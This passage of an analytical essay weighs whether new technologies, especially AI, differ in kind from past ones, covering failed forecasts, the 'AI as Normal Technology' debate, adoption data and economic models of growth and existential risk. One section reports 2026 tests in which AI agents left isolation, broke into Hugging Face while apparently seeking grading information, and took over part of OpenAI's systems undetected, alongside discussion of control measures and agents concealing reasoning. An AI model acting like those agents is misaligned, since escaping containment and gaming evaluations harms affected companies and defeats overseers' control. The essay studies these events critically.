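| C. P. Snow, 1960: without an agreement to restrain the arms race, nuclear bombs will go off within ten years | No country has used one in war since 1945 | Governments banned most nuclear tests in 1963, but the arms race continued |
| John F. Kennedy, 1963: 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s | Nine have them today | Governments agreed on a treaty against their spread in 1968 |
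| Paul Ehrlich, 1968: hundreds of millions of people will starve in the 1970s | Famines killed a few million | Farmers planted high-yielding wheat and rice, which were already spreading |
| Many commentators, 1990s: computers will fail across the world on 1 January 2000 | Minor faults | Organizations spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs |

Governments have also overreacted to new technologies. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), by Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, describes how the United States once restricted the export of encryption software because it feared criminals would use it to hide from the police. The government even opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. It eventually dropped most of the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

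The most famous failed warning led to a bet. In 1980 the economist Julian Simon offered to bet that raw materials would get cheaper, and let his opponents choose the materials. Ehrlich, a biologist who expected population growth to make them scarce, accepted with two colleagues. They chose $200 worth each of copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten. The loser would pay the change in the total price, after inflation, over ten years. By 1990 the world had gained about 800 million people, but all five metals were cheaper after inflation. Together they had lost more than half their value, and Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07.

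Simon was right, but he was also lucky in which decade the bet covered. The historian Paul Sabin reports in *The Bet* (2013) that economists reran the wager for every ten-year period between 1900 and 2008 and found that Ehrlich's side would have won a little over 60 percent of the time. The investor Jeremy Grantham calculated that if the original bet had run until 2011, Simon would have lost on four of the five metals. Simon's defenders reply that raw material prices, adjusted for inflation, fell over most of a century. These results are compatible, because prices can rise in most decades and still fall over a century if a few decades bring large drops. One decade of metal prices therefore could not show whether humanity was running out of resources.

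The wager also tested a different sort of claim from Joy's. Ehrlich expected people to run short of familiar materials. When a metal became expensive, people could dig new mines, use less of it or switch to something else, as they had before. His defeat shows that those responses still worked in the 1980s, but it provides very little evidence about a technology that might make them too slow.

### What failed warnings prove

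A warning can fail to come true because there was no danger, because people acted on it, or because they were lucky. Counting failed warnings mixes these cases together. Suppose people hear 20 warnings, of which 15 are baseless and 5 concern real dangers that they avert. A historian would count no disasters in 20 warnings, and by Laplace's rule the chance that the next warning will come true would be 1 in 22, or about 5 percent. But a quarter of the warnings were about real dangers, so people who stopped listening because of this record would face disaster far more often than that.

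The year 2000 problem shows how hard it is to tell a false alarm from a warning that people heeded. ITWeb's *We need AI governance, not superintelligence hype* mocks talk of a computer apocalypse but notes that the fault was real and took a lot of repair and testing. Countries that did little of this work also had few failures, which suggests that some of the money was wasted. But those countries also benefited from repairs that large software companies made for everyone. The ozone layer is a much clearer case of a heeded warning.

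Experts' reassurances can be wrong too, as they were about CFCs and the Castle Bravo test. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander makes a similar charge against Pinker, the best-known defender of the argument from past progress. He claims that with each new generation of OpenAI's GPT models since 2019, Pinker has thought it implausible that AI would become much more intelligent. As Alexander summarizes it, Pinker reasoned that any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only through observation and experiment. That may well be true, but the models still improved.

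Failed warnings are still a good reason to be sceptical of the next one, especially if it comes with a confident date. Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* complains that journalists in September 2026 repeated AI researchers' estimates of the chance of human extinction while hardly questioning where the numbers came from. People who build a technology know how it works, but they have no special knowledge of how societies respond to it. But it is better to check the mechanism a warning describes, because past exaggeration can't show whether a particular safeguard still works.

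### The case that AI is a normal technology

The main dispute today about whether a new technology differs in kind concerns AI. The best-known argument for continuity is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. It argues that AI's effects will take decades to unfold and that people can keep control of it without drastic laws or scientific breakthroughs. "Normal" doesn't imply that the effects will be small, since the essay also counts electricity and the internet as normal technologies.

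Five months later, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they added that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable either. Chatbots that flatter their users, and the delusions some users developed, surprised most observers, while the widely predicted use of AI to manipulate elections had not materialized. They would have called the essay "AI as Technology" if that title had made clear their disagreement with people who expect superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities.

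They predict slow change because a laboratory discovery takes a long time to affect the economy. Narayanan's slides, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, divide this process into four stages. The table adds the main causes of delay that the two give in their essays.

| Stage | Example | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|
| New methods | Large language models | The cost of computing, and researchers crowding around the same ideas |
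| Products | An AI code editor | Making a capable system reliable |
| Early adoption | Individuals creating simple apps with AI | Changing habits and learning to avoid mistakes |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalization | Reorganizing firms and changing laws |

Electricity is their main precedent. It hardly showed up in productivity figures for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first power station. Factory owners gained little until they redesigned whole buildings around production lines, reorganized the work and trained people differently.

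Safety concerns cause further delay. A computer can learn chess by playing millions of games against itself in a few hours, but developers of self-driving cars needed more than two decades because a mistake on a real road could kill someone. Hospitals also had trouble with a program meant to detect sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection. It did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in practice. It had relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do after they suspect an infection.

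These delays still give people time to notice and correct harms, which was an important condition of past progress. Narayanan and Kapoor don't claim to predict what comes after this period. They compare themselves to someone at the start of the Industrial Revolution, who could usefully have thought about factories but not about computers. They also leave out military AI and admit in the guide that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself.

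### Why they think people can keep control

Narayanan and Kapoor prefer to discuss power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment, rather than intelligence. Modern people are hardly more intelligent by nature than their distant ancestors, but better tools give them far more power. By the same reasoning, a person with an AI system can do whatever the system can do, and more. They predict that AI won't be much better than trained people with simple tools at forecasting elections or persuading people to act against their own interests.

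They break the fear of losing control into two steps. AI systems become more capable, which gives them more power, and people then lose control of powerful systems. Researchers who worry about superintelligence usually think nobody can prevent the first step, so they work on alignment, which means making AI systems reliably act as people intend. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather keep capable systems from getting much power in the first place. They suggest methods that engineers already use, such as:

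- giving a program access only to what its task requires
- monitoring what it does and stopping it automatically when it crosses a set limit
- making its actions reversible
- using simpler, more reliable programs to watch the complicated ones

They expect firms to use such methods because unreliable products lose money. Among developers of self-driving cars, Waymo was the most cautious and became the leader, while Cruise and Uber had worse safety records and left the business. They apply the same reasoning to a famous story in which someone tells an AI to make paperclips and it seizes the world's resources to make more. They argue that such a system would have failed simpler tests long before anyone gave it that much power. For example, people would soon stop using a robot that stole paperclips when told to fetch them quickly.

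Social media is an awkward case for the claim that the market rewards safety. It is hard to prove that a recommendation program caused a particular harm, so customers and regulators put little pressure on the companies. The market therefore rewards safety only where people can see who caused the damage.

"AI as Normal Technology" calls catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that further research might show the true risk to be zero. It compares this risk to that of an asteroid strike. Early in 2025, astronomers gave an asteroid a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and later measurements ruled out a collision. But the comparison doesn't justify much delay, since astronomers rushed to measure the orbit. AI's risks are also harder to measure than an asteroid's because they depend on what many companies, governments and criminals decide to do, which makes them more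 like the risk of nuclear war.

### Slow adoption and similarity

Critics of the essay argue that slow adoption doesn't show that AI resembles electricity in other respects. How quickly hospitals and law firms adopt a product depends mostly on how those institutions work. Farming spread gradually, over thousands of years, and still left many people with worse health and permanent rulers. Gradual change gives people time to respond, but they also have to see what is happening and be able to stop it.

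Narayanan and Kapoor largely accept the distinction. The guide describes their arguments about the economy and about safety as mostly separate, so a reader could accept one and reject the other. In their 2026 essay on government intervention, they say that an attacker can use a technology to do harm before organizations adopt it. Their case for safety therefore depends on whether defences and controls work, and slow growth in business use is not evidence that they do.

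*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, Scott Alexander's reply to Narayanan and Kapoor for the AI Futures Project, disputes six of their claims, including that advanced AI will spread slowly and that control is enough without alignment. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that he had mostly talked past them, but the two sides do disagree about causes. Alexander thinks a great deal depends on whether AI can improve itself. Narayanan and Kapoor think this matters less, because the obstacles are experiments, regulations and people's habits, which are outside the machine. If they are right, a much better AI system would still have to wait years for a drug trial, whereas if Alexander is right, it could find ways to learn the same thing with fewer trials.

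A forum post, *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, raises a simpler objection. In an interview, Narayanan imagined that the head of a company might hand over most big decisions to AI systems. The post questions how that could be normal, since the internet never took over anyone's judgement. A commenter noted that Narayanan had said he would change his view significantly if a fairly general personal assistant worked without special preparation in 2025 or 2026.

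Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn't magic. It's just weird* (2025) objects that AI is far more unknowable than electricity or the internet. This difference is probably smaller than it looks. Edison's first power station opened in 1882, fifteen years before anyone discovered the electron, and people could use electricity safely because wires and fuses behaved consistently. Safety depends on whether engineers can predict how a system will behave, and AI agents are much less predictable than wires.

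### How quickly people are using AI

The evidence on adoption has mostly supported Narayanan and Kapoor, although part of it is now old. In August 2024, about 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study that estimated this use took up only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of all working hours. The share of doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose from 11 percent in 2023 to 12 percent in 2024. Almost a year after OpenAI released its first "thinking" models, which work through a problem before answering, fewer than 1 percent of ChatGPT's users turned to them on any given day.

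Businesses have also been slow to adopt AI. The US Census Bureau found that the share of American firms using AI to produce goods or services rose from 3.7 percent in the autumn of 2023 to 9.7 percent in August 2025, almost three years after ChatGPT appeared. The share has continued to rise since. Thompson observed in May 2026 that economic growth was average, unemployment was below 5 percent, and the number and pay of radiologists, whom many people had expected AI to replace, were still rising.

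Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions about AI's abilities have held up less well. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, which compares human and machine forecasts, language models have already passed the median member of the public, and a simple projection suggests they will match the best human forecasters by mid-2027. That wouldn't refute Narayanan and Kapoor, who predicted only that AI would not do much better than trained people, but it would leave their prediction little room for error.

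### The incidents of 2026

The strongest evidence that new technologies differ in kind from old ones comes from tests in which AI agents did things their developers had not authorized. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, and had made them less likely to refuse such tasks. Agents that were supposed to be isolated got access to the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) summarizes the work of the independent investigators Redwood Research and METR, who estimate that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files and that about 700 took part in the attack. The agents seem to have been looking for information about how the test would be graded.

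80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* reports that most of the agents stopped suddenly on 12 July, for unknown reasons, and that Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day. It also reports that OpenAI's alarm did not go off until 19 July, after agents in a separate test had gained control of part of the company's computer system. Hugging Face had already told the public about the break-in by then, according to Hendrix (2026) in *How the OpenAI-Hugging Face Hack May Affect the Geopolitics of AI Governance*.

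People disagree about what kind of failure this was. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, by the AI policy institute IAPS, treats it as a warning that developers are struggling to contain increasingly autonomous systems, and predicts more serious incidents. Many security specialists instead blame carelessness. Olson (2026), in *Don't be seduced by the language of AI*, agrees, and says OpenAI spotted warning signs months earlier and failed to act. She objects to a popular account that described the agents as a civilization whose members felt frustration and sacrificed themselves. Marcus (2026), in *Dwarkesh Patels’s wildly popular but dangerously misleading account*, quotes a similar objection from the neuroscientist Anil Seth, who still accepts that the agents did unexpectedly bad things.

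Olson and Seth are right about the language, but the agents could differ in kind from earlier technologies without feeling anything. The difference depends on whether a restriction that would have held an ordinary program failed to hold these agents, and it did. Human negligence contributes to most industrial accidents too, but it was more dangerous with these agents because an ordinary program in a badly secured test environment would usually have stayed where it was.

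There are also reasons for caution about the details. The investigators used AI systems to help them go through roughly 1,300 very long records, and MINT Research reports that these systems repeatedly left out evidence, made mistakes and sounded too confident. Some of the main findings emerged only after OpenAI supplied more complete data.

### How Narayanan and Kapoor changed their view

In September 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* that known methods of control would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, and that companies should be liable for what their agents do. They also admitted that they had paid too little attention to dangers that arise while companies develop and test AI, had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and had underestimated how fast AI could improve in particular fields,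 such as cyberattacks.

These concessions are larger than they may appear. A year earlier, the guide had said that the benefits and risks of AI arise when people deploy it, not while they are developing it, and this was the reason for not worrying much about how fast its abilities grow. The attack on Hugging Face happened during a test, before any customer could adopt the system, so slow adoption offered no protection. The guide also said that control didn't seem particularly hard. They now describe it as an unsolved problem that will need much more investment as agents improve, though they are cautiously optimistic that control can keep up.

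Narayanan and Kapoor believe the incidents support another of their claims, the continuity hypothesis. AI agents' misbehaviour became public while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and were bad at hiding their tracks, and the public reacted fiercely. People have usually learned to manage a technology this way, through small accidents that come before large ones. Some of the repairs have been ordinary too. After the attack, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced stricter controls and a system that alerts staff to serious warnings within minutes on any day of the week.

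The evidence that agents are bad at hiding is weaker than it looks, because people can only study the incidents that somebody noticed. OpenAI missed a large attack by its own agents for about a week, which suggests it could have missed smaller ones entirely. The public reaction also has to change what companies do, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that it might not.

Narayanan and Kapoor think that over the next few years companies can keep such incidents under control by using existing methods properly and paying for better ones. Many safety researchers expect the incidents to become more common and more damaging over that period, as agents grow more capable and learn to conceal their reasoning. Counting incidents may not settle the disagreement, because better monitoring will also uncover more of them. A serious breach at a company that had used every known method of control would be much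 stronger evidence that AI differs in kind, because nobody could blame it on carelessness.

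## Whether greater power also brings greater safety

Defenders of progress have one best answer to the fear of new dangers, that human power includes the power to deal with them. Containing AI agents or replacing a harmful chemical takes money and knowledge, and a more powerful society has more of both.

### The case that people solve the problems they create

Mokyr (2013), in *Technopessimism Is Bunk*, describes progress as a chain in which each solution tends to create a new problem to solve. Coal replaced windmills and horses but caused smog in London, and burning fossil fuels now warms the climate, which he hopes cheap renewable energy will remedy. People found poisons for malarial mosquitoes and tuberculosis bacteria, but the survivors evolved resistance, so researchers had to resume their work. Mokyr calls this "two steps forward and one step back" and admits that nothing guarantees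 it will continue.

The physicist David Deutsch argues more generally in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that problems are inevitable but soluble, because people can achieve anything the laws of physics allow if they have the right knowledge. He also argues that a cautious society isn't safe, because it will eventually meet a danger it did not foresee and need wealth and knowledge to respond. He is right about cautious societies, but a soluble problem can still kill people before anyone solves it. Mokyr's examples all developed over decades, which gave people time to find solutions.

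Jason Crawford treats safety as part of progress rather than an obstacle to it, so a fire sprinkler is as much an achievement of industrial civilization as a steam engine. This is a useful correction to forecasts that include new dangers but leave out new protections. But if "progress" includes safety by definition, we still don't know whether the next increase in power will count as progress.

### Deaths from disasters and accidents

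In January 2010 an earthquake of magnitude 7.0 killed at least 100,000 people in Haiti. The next month Chile, which was about ten times as rich per person, had an earthquake that released roughly 500 times as much energy, and about 500 people died. The comparison exaggerates the effect of wealth, because the Haitian earthquake struck close to the capital. But in 2005 the economist Matthew Kahn found, using data from 73 countries, that rich countries had about as many natural disasters as poor ones but fewer deaths from them.

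Work also became safer. About 61 of every 100,000 American workers died in industrial accidents in 1913, compared with fewer than 4 today. In Elizabeth Kopits and Maureen Cropper's study of 88 countries from 1963 to 1999, road deaths per person first rose with income, as more people bought vehicles, and then fell once average income passed about $8,600 a year in 1985 prices. Economists call this pattern a Kuznets curve, after Simon Kuznets, who thought inequality followed it as countries developed.

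Wealth is not the only cause of these gains. A cyclone killed about 300,000 people in what is now Bangladesh in 1970, and recent storms of similar strength have killed far fewer, although the country is still fairly poor. Much of the difference comes from warnings and shelters, which are cheap. This supports the optimist's case, because it shows that knowledge can save lives before a country gets rich.

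All these dangers are local and frequent, so people can learn from one disaster before the next. There is much less evidence about global dangers. In 2019 the Global Health Security Index ranked the United States as the country best prepared for an epidemic, and covid then killed more than a million Americans. No comparable data exist for nuclear war or engineered pandemics, and some of the richest countries built most of the nuclear weapons.

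### Tabarrok's answer to Bostrom

Maxwell Tabarrok, in *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, accepts for the sake of argument that Nick Bostrom's urn of inventions contains black balls, but adds that other inventions can counter them. Cheap vaccines or better protective equipment, for example, could make bioterrorism far less deadly. He assumes that every black ball has at least one such countermeasure, and that a society that had discovered everything would be safe. On these assumptions, the danger lies only in discovering a black ball before its countermeasure.

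He concludes that people should draw many balls at once, because a black ball and its antidote may come out together. The benefit is small unless people draw a large share of the urn at a time. In an urn of 100 balls with one black ball and one antidote, the black ball comes out before the antidote half the time if people draw one ball at a time, and about 45 percent of the time if they draw ten at a time.

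Tabarrok's argument about speed is better. If people can survive for a while after drawing a black ball, faster research shortens the wait for the antidote. At a risk of 2 percent a year, the total risk is about 18 percent over a ten-year wait and about 10 percent over a five-year wait. But people also have to manufacture the antidote and persuade others to use it, which faster research may not speed up. Tabarrok also thinks an antidote to every black ball almost certainly exists, because useful inventions vastly outnumber disastrous ones, but this doesn't show that any useful invention counters a particular weapon.

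He also objects to Bostrom's remedy of global surveillance. States have carried out many of the worst mass killings in history, and he thinks a world government with total surveillance would itself be a threat to humanity.

### A model of growth and risk

In a 2020 paper, Leopold Aschenbrenner formalized the claim that wealth pays for protection. His summary, which appears in the forum post *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, was that "it is stagnation that is risky and it is growth that leads to safety".

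Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, developed the idea further. They study existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of welfare. The hazard rate δ is the chance of such a catastrophe per year, given that none has happened yet. Technology A is the most that people could consume, and they choose to consume a share *x* of it. They give up the rest for safety, either by spending on protection or by banning risky ways of producing things. The model has two main equations:

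- Consumption: C = A*x*
- Hazard rate: δ = *k*A<sup>α</sup>*x*<sup>β</sup>, where *k* is a constant, β is greater than α, and α is greater than zero

Suppose α is 1 and β is 2. If technology doubles and people go on consuming everything they can, the hazard rate doubles. If they instead keep consumption at its old level, *x* falls by half. That divides the hazard rate by four, while the better technology doubles it, so the rate halves overall. With these values, a society that spends all its new wealth on safety becomes safer.

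A planner who weighs consumption against survival produces a Kuznets curve in the following steps.

1. While people are poor, extra consumption is very valuable to them, so they accept each risky technology and the hazard rate rises.
2. As they get richer, extra consumption adds less to their lives, while their lives become more valuable to them.
3. Eventually it is worth giving up some consumption for safety.
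4. After that, the share they give up keeps growing and the hazard rate falls.

In their simulation, Trammell and Aschenbrenner set the present risk of existential catastrophe at about 0.1 percent a year. The risk rises for about 25 years and then declines, and humanity's chance of never suffering such a catastrophe is about 65 percent. If technology jumped ahead by ten years today, this chance would rise by about 0.7 percentage points. Their formulas imply that in the long run consumption would grow by 0.8 percent a year, although 2 percent would be possible, and that people would end up giving up nearly all their potential output for the sake of safety. Faster growth helps in this model largely because it brings forward a time of severe restrictions, so the result does not support growth without regulation.

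### The condition for long-run survival

In the model, humanity has any chance of surviving in the long run only if the parameter γ is greater than 1. This parameter measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When someone's consumption doubles, the value of one more dollar to them is divided by 2<sup>γ</sup>.

A good planner gives up consumption for safety until the last bit given up is worth as much as the safety gained. If γ is above 1, a 1 percent rise in consumption is worth less the richer people are, while the value of civilization levels off. The planner therefore keeps reducing the hazard rate, fast enough that its total over all future time is finite.

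If γ is exactly 1, the hazard rate falls only in proportion to 1/*t*, where *t* is time. The cumulative hazard then increases as much between years 200 and 400 as between years 100 and 200, so it grows without limit and catastrophe is certain eventually.

The happiness surveys fit a logarithmic curve, for which γ is 1. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use 1.5, citing economists' estimates based on how people save and take risks. Both are reasonable ways of measuring the value of money, but in their model catastrophe is certain if γ is 1, while survival is possible if it is 1.5.

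There is some evidence that richer societies shift towards safety. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) gives the sharp rise in research spending on alternative energy as a possible example. But energy companies also hope to make money from this research, and governments want to import less fuel, so this spending is weak evidence about dangers that no one would profit from reducing.

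### How much risk growth is worth

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones asked how much risk of extinction people should accept for faster growth. In one version of his model, AI makes incomes grow by 10 percent a year but has a 1 percent chance each year of killing everyone, and people choose when to stop using it. He found that people with logarithmic preferences would accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. According to Stanford GSB, their incomes would rise about 50-fold in return.

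A simple calculation shows why. Suppose a year of life is now worth six times a year's consumption. With γ at 1, another year of growth adds 0.1 to well-being on this scale, while a 1 percent chance of death subtracts 0.06. People should continue pursuing growth until well-being has risen from 6 to 10, when the loss also reaches 0.1. The table gives the results for higher values of γ.

| γ | Years before people stop | Income compared with the start | Total risk of extinction |
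|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.3 times | 2% |

When γ is 2 or more, the good that extra income can do is limited, so people soon have little reason to risk extinction for it. The benefit of longer life is not limited in this way. Jones found that even with γ at 3, people would accept a 25 percent risk of extinction if AI could halve death rates from other causes, because dying of cancer is as bad for a person as dying in a catastrophe. That reasoning counts only the people now alive, and anyone who also cares whether humanity has a future should accept much less risk.

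In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) estimates how much spending on protection is justified. American policymakers value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than the country produces per person in a year. If the danger is spread over two decades, spending 5 percent of national income a year could be justified, provided the spending works. In most of his scenarios, spending at least 1 percent of national income is justified even if future generations are given no weight. Stanford GSB (2026) puts that 1 percent at more than $310 billion a year, and Jones says the right amount is "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

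The response to covid supports the claim that rich societies value safety, at least once they can see the danger. Jones estimates that the United States gave up about 4 percent of its national income to deal with a risk of death of roughly 0.3 percent. But it did so after the pandemic had started, which would be too late for a catastrophe that leaves no survivors.

### Coordination and the price of safety

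Trammell and Aschenbrenner's Kuznets curve depends on a single planner who chooses the best policy for everyone, though the planner may care little about the distant future. In an online discussion of Aschenbrenner's early draft, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, one reader worried that competition between states could change the result. The Cold War supports this worry. The United States and the Soviet Union both became much richer after 1945, yet the world's stock of nuclear warheads grew to about 70,000 by 1986. Each government bought weapons partly because it feared the other, and economic growth let both buy more.

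The models also assume that spending on safety can reduce the danger enough. If β were no greater than α, people could not reduce the danger by spending their new wealth on protection, and they could avoid catastrophe only by letting consumption fall towards zero. Aschenbrenner acknowledged in 2020 that catastrophe might be impossible to avert if the danger grows quickly with the size of the economy and research has diminishing returns. No one has measured α or β for existential risks. We can't estimate them from data on road deaths, because seat belts may reduce risk much more for the same money than any defence against a new weapon.

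Growth alone also does not guarantee that safety becomes more valuable. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) models how computing power is divided between safety research and other uses. It assumes that each extra unit of AI services is equally valuable no matter how much people already have, which removes the reason for richer societies to care more about safety.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) points out that the earlier models describe an economy that humans still run. If AI systems ran it instead, with goals that people had fixed before realizing that growth was dangerous, perhaps nobody would choose to pay for protection.

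Even if people remain in charge, safety measures may not improve faster when technology does. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which technology makes the world more dangerous while safety policies improve at a fixed pace. Humanity has some chance of surviving if technology grows in proportion to the square root of time, but none if it grows somewhat faster than in proportion to time. Laws and treaties may also improve at a fixed pace, since better technology doesn't make politicians negotiate faster.

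### Danger per year and danger per discovery

*AI acceleration*, a post on the newsletter Faster, Please!, offers a popular version of the argument for developing AI faster. If developing AI safely takes ten steps, taking them in five years instead of twenty means less time exposed to danger. This argument holds if the danger depends on how long people spend at each level of technology, but not if it comes from the steps themselves.

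| Source of danger | Total risk if ten steps take 20 years | Total risk if ten steps take 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% for each year | 18% | 5% |
| 1% for each step | 10% | 10% |

Researchers distinguish state risk from transition risk. Nuclear arsenals are mainly a state risk, because they are dangerous for as long as they exist. Inventing a new technology, which Bostrom compares to drawing a ball from an urn, is a transition risk, because the danger comes from the change itself.

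Paul Christiano's objection that faster progress brings new problems forward about as fast as solutions applies to transition risk. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model of state risk, a brief acceleration does not change safety policy at any given level of technology, so it reduces risk only by shortening the time spent at that level. A longer acceleration can also make people more careful in advance, because they have a better future to protect.

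Trammell and Aschenbrenner agree that the effect of speed on transition risk is ambiguous. They let the hazard rate grow with the speed of progress raised to a power ζ. Without safety policy, acceleration lowers total risk if ζ is below 1, makes no difference if ζ equals 1, and raises it if ζ is above 1. Once people have begun to give up consumption for safety, this threshold rises from 1 to 1 + β/(γ − 1), or 5 with the values in the simulation. But they warn that this exaggerates the benefit, because the model assumes that one safety measure can cover many experiments. Monitoring sewage for new germs works that way, but protective equipment doesn't, since every laboratory needs its own.

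The disagreement depends on how much of the danger comes from things people already have. In the discussion of Aschenbrenner's draft, one participant guessed that most of the current risk comes from existing weapons and an unstable climate, so stopping growth might reduce it only from 1 percent a century to 0.8 percent. On that view, stopping now would leave people exposed to most of the present danger indefinitely. Another participant thought the danger from present technology was low and most of the risk would come from future inventions, in which case stopping would avoid most of the danger but give up enormous benefits.

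In a newer version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate that minimizes risk is typically above zero and may easily be high. This is a good reason to doubt that stagnation is safe, but much weaker evidence for any particular growth rate, because so much depends on numbers that nobody has measured.

### Thorstad's doubts about a time of perils

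Many people who worry about existential risk believe that humanity is in a "time of perils", in which the danger is high but will fall to a very low level if we survive. The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that there are good grounds for believing both claims. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord, for example, put the risk over the next century at about one in six. For humanity to have an even chance of lasting another million years, the average risk would have to be about 0.007 percent a century, some 2,400 times lower.

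Thorstad considers the Kuznets curve the best argument for such a fall in risk, according to a forum summary of his paper *High Risk, Low Reward*. He objects that Aschenbrenner's 2020 model ties risk to consumption, while the most worrying risks plausibly come from technology. A rich society could consume less and still know how to make a dangerous germ.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe their newer model resolves this objection, because technology now raises the hazard rate directly. That meets part of the objection, but the condition that β exceeds α still means that more technology makes people safer whenever they hold consumption steady, which is close to what Thorstad doubts. The model shows how a time of perils could end with enough effective spending on safety, but whether such spending is possible depends on engineering, biology and diplomacy.

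Defenders of progress can also reply that the present risk is tiny, so it doesn't need to fall by a factor of thousands. But they need evidence that the risk is tiny, and humanity's survival so far provides little.

### Ord's argument about advancing progress

Ord asks what would happen if all forms of progress, including moral and political progress, moved ahead by a year and stayed ahead. Suppose humanity has five years left, and the quality of life in those years would be 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The result depends on whether humanity also ends a year earlier.

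| Case | Quality in each remaining year | Total | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advance | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 15 | |
| Progress moves forward, end date fixed | 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 20 | +5 |
| Progress and the end both move forward | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 14 | −1 |

If humanity's end date is fixed, for example by an approaching asteroid, speeding up progress by a year replaces a poor year with an excellent one. If progress itself brings about the end, for example through a weapon that someone is bound to invent at a certain stage, the speed-up removes a year and adds nothing at the end. Life would be better in each remaining year, and historians would record only improvement, but the total quality of life across all years would be lower. Ord therefore thinks the historical evidence on quality of life could be irrelevant to whether to speed up progress.

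Ord does not claim that advancing progress is bad or say which kind of ending is more likely. He allows that progress may be better than stagnation. He calls himself "a natural optimist and an advocate for progress" and hopes someone will fill the gap in the argument.

The size of the possible gain may make up for part of this gap. In this example the gain is five times the loss, so advancing progress is worthwhile on average if the chance of a fixed end date is above one in six. If life will eventually be far better than it is now, even a small chance of a fixed end date is enough. The loss is also only the value of the skipped year, and someone who believes that factory farming makes the present world worse than nothing would be glad to skip that year.

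Other possibilities lie between a fixed end date and one that moves with progress. If danger depends on time spent at each level of technology, skipping a year of progress avoids that year's danger, and humanity may last longer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model of state risk describes this case. But natural dangers are small, so a defender of faster progress has to show that it reduces the dangers people create. Ord points out that this would be a new argument, about how long humanity lasts rather than how well people live.

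Ord suggests that economists often miss the problem because they assume that progress goes on forever or that benefits count for less the later they arrive. If the future is endless, there is no final year to lose by moving everything forward. Discounting later benefits makes an earlier end seem like a small loss, but the case for faster progress then rests partly on caring less about the people who would have lived last.

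### Favouring protective technologies

Bostrom has proposed differential technological development, which means speeding up technologies that protect people and slowing those that endanger them. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that this could work better than changing the overall pace of technology. For example, they suggest that supporting vaccines while discouraging technologies that help people engineer germs may do more to prevent a catastrophic pandemic than speeding or slowing all research.

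Ord accepts the idea but points out a consequence that few advocates of progress would welcome. If advancing everything would be bad and advancing some parts would be good, advancing only the remaining parts must be worse than advancing everything. Those parts might include much of ordinary science and economic growth, so his reasoning could favour delaying technology while advancing moral and institutional progress.

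Tabarrok gives several reasons to doubt that governments could do this well.

- They can't foresee distant uses. Nobody working on early quantum mechanics could have known that it would contribute to nuclear weapons.
- Protective research can help attackers. Cheaper ways to make vaccines may also make it cheaper to produce germs.
- Rules are imprecise, so a ban on a dangerous line of work may also delay its antidote.
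- The most dangerous users are the least likely to obey. If the United Nations banned laser enrichment of uranium, companies that build power stations would comply, but North Korea might not.
- Industries can capture regulators and turn the rules to their own advantage.

These are serious objections to bans, and they add to John von Neumann's doubts that people could suppress dangerous technologies selectively. They are weaker objections to funding protection, because we can predict fairly safely that better masks and cleaner indoor air will help defenders more than attackers, even though we can't predict the distant uses of physics. Tabarrok himself approves of researchers choosing to avoid obviously dangerous work.

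Paying for protection also requires less cooperation between countries than restricting research. A country that stockpiles masks protects its own people whatever its neighbours do. A ban on a line of research would need worldwide enforcement, as von Neumann argued. Paying for protection is therefore more practical, but it can't replace restrictions on a weapon for which nobody has found a defence.
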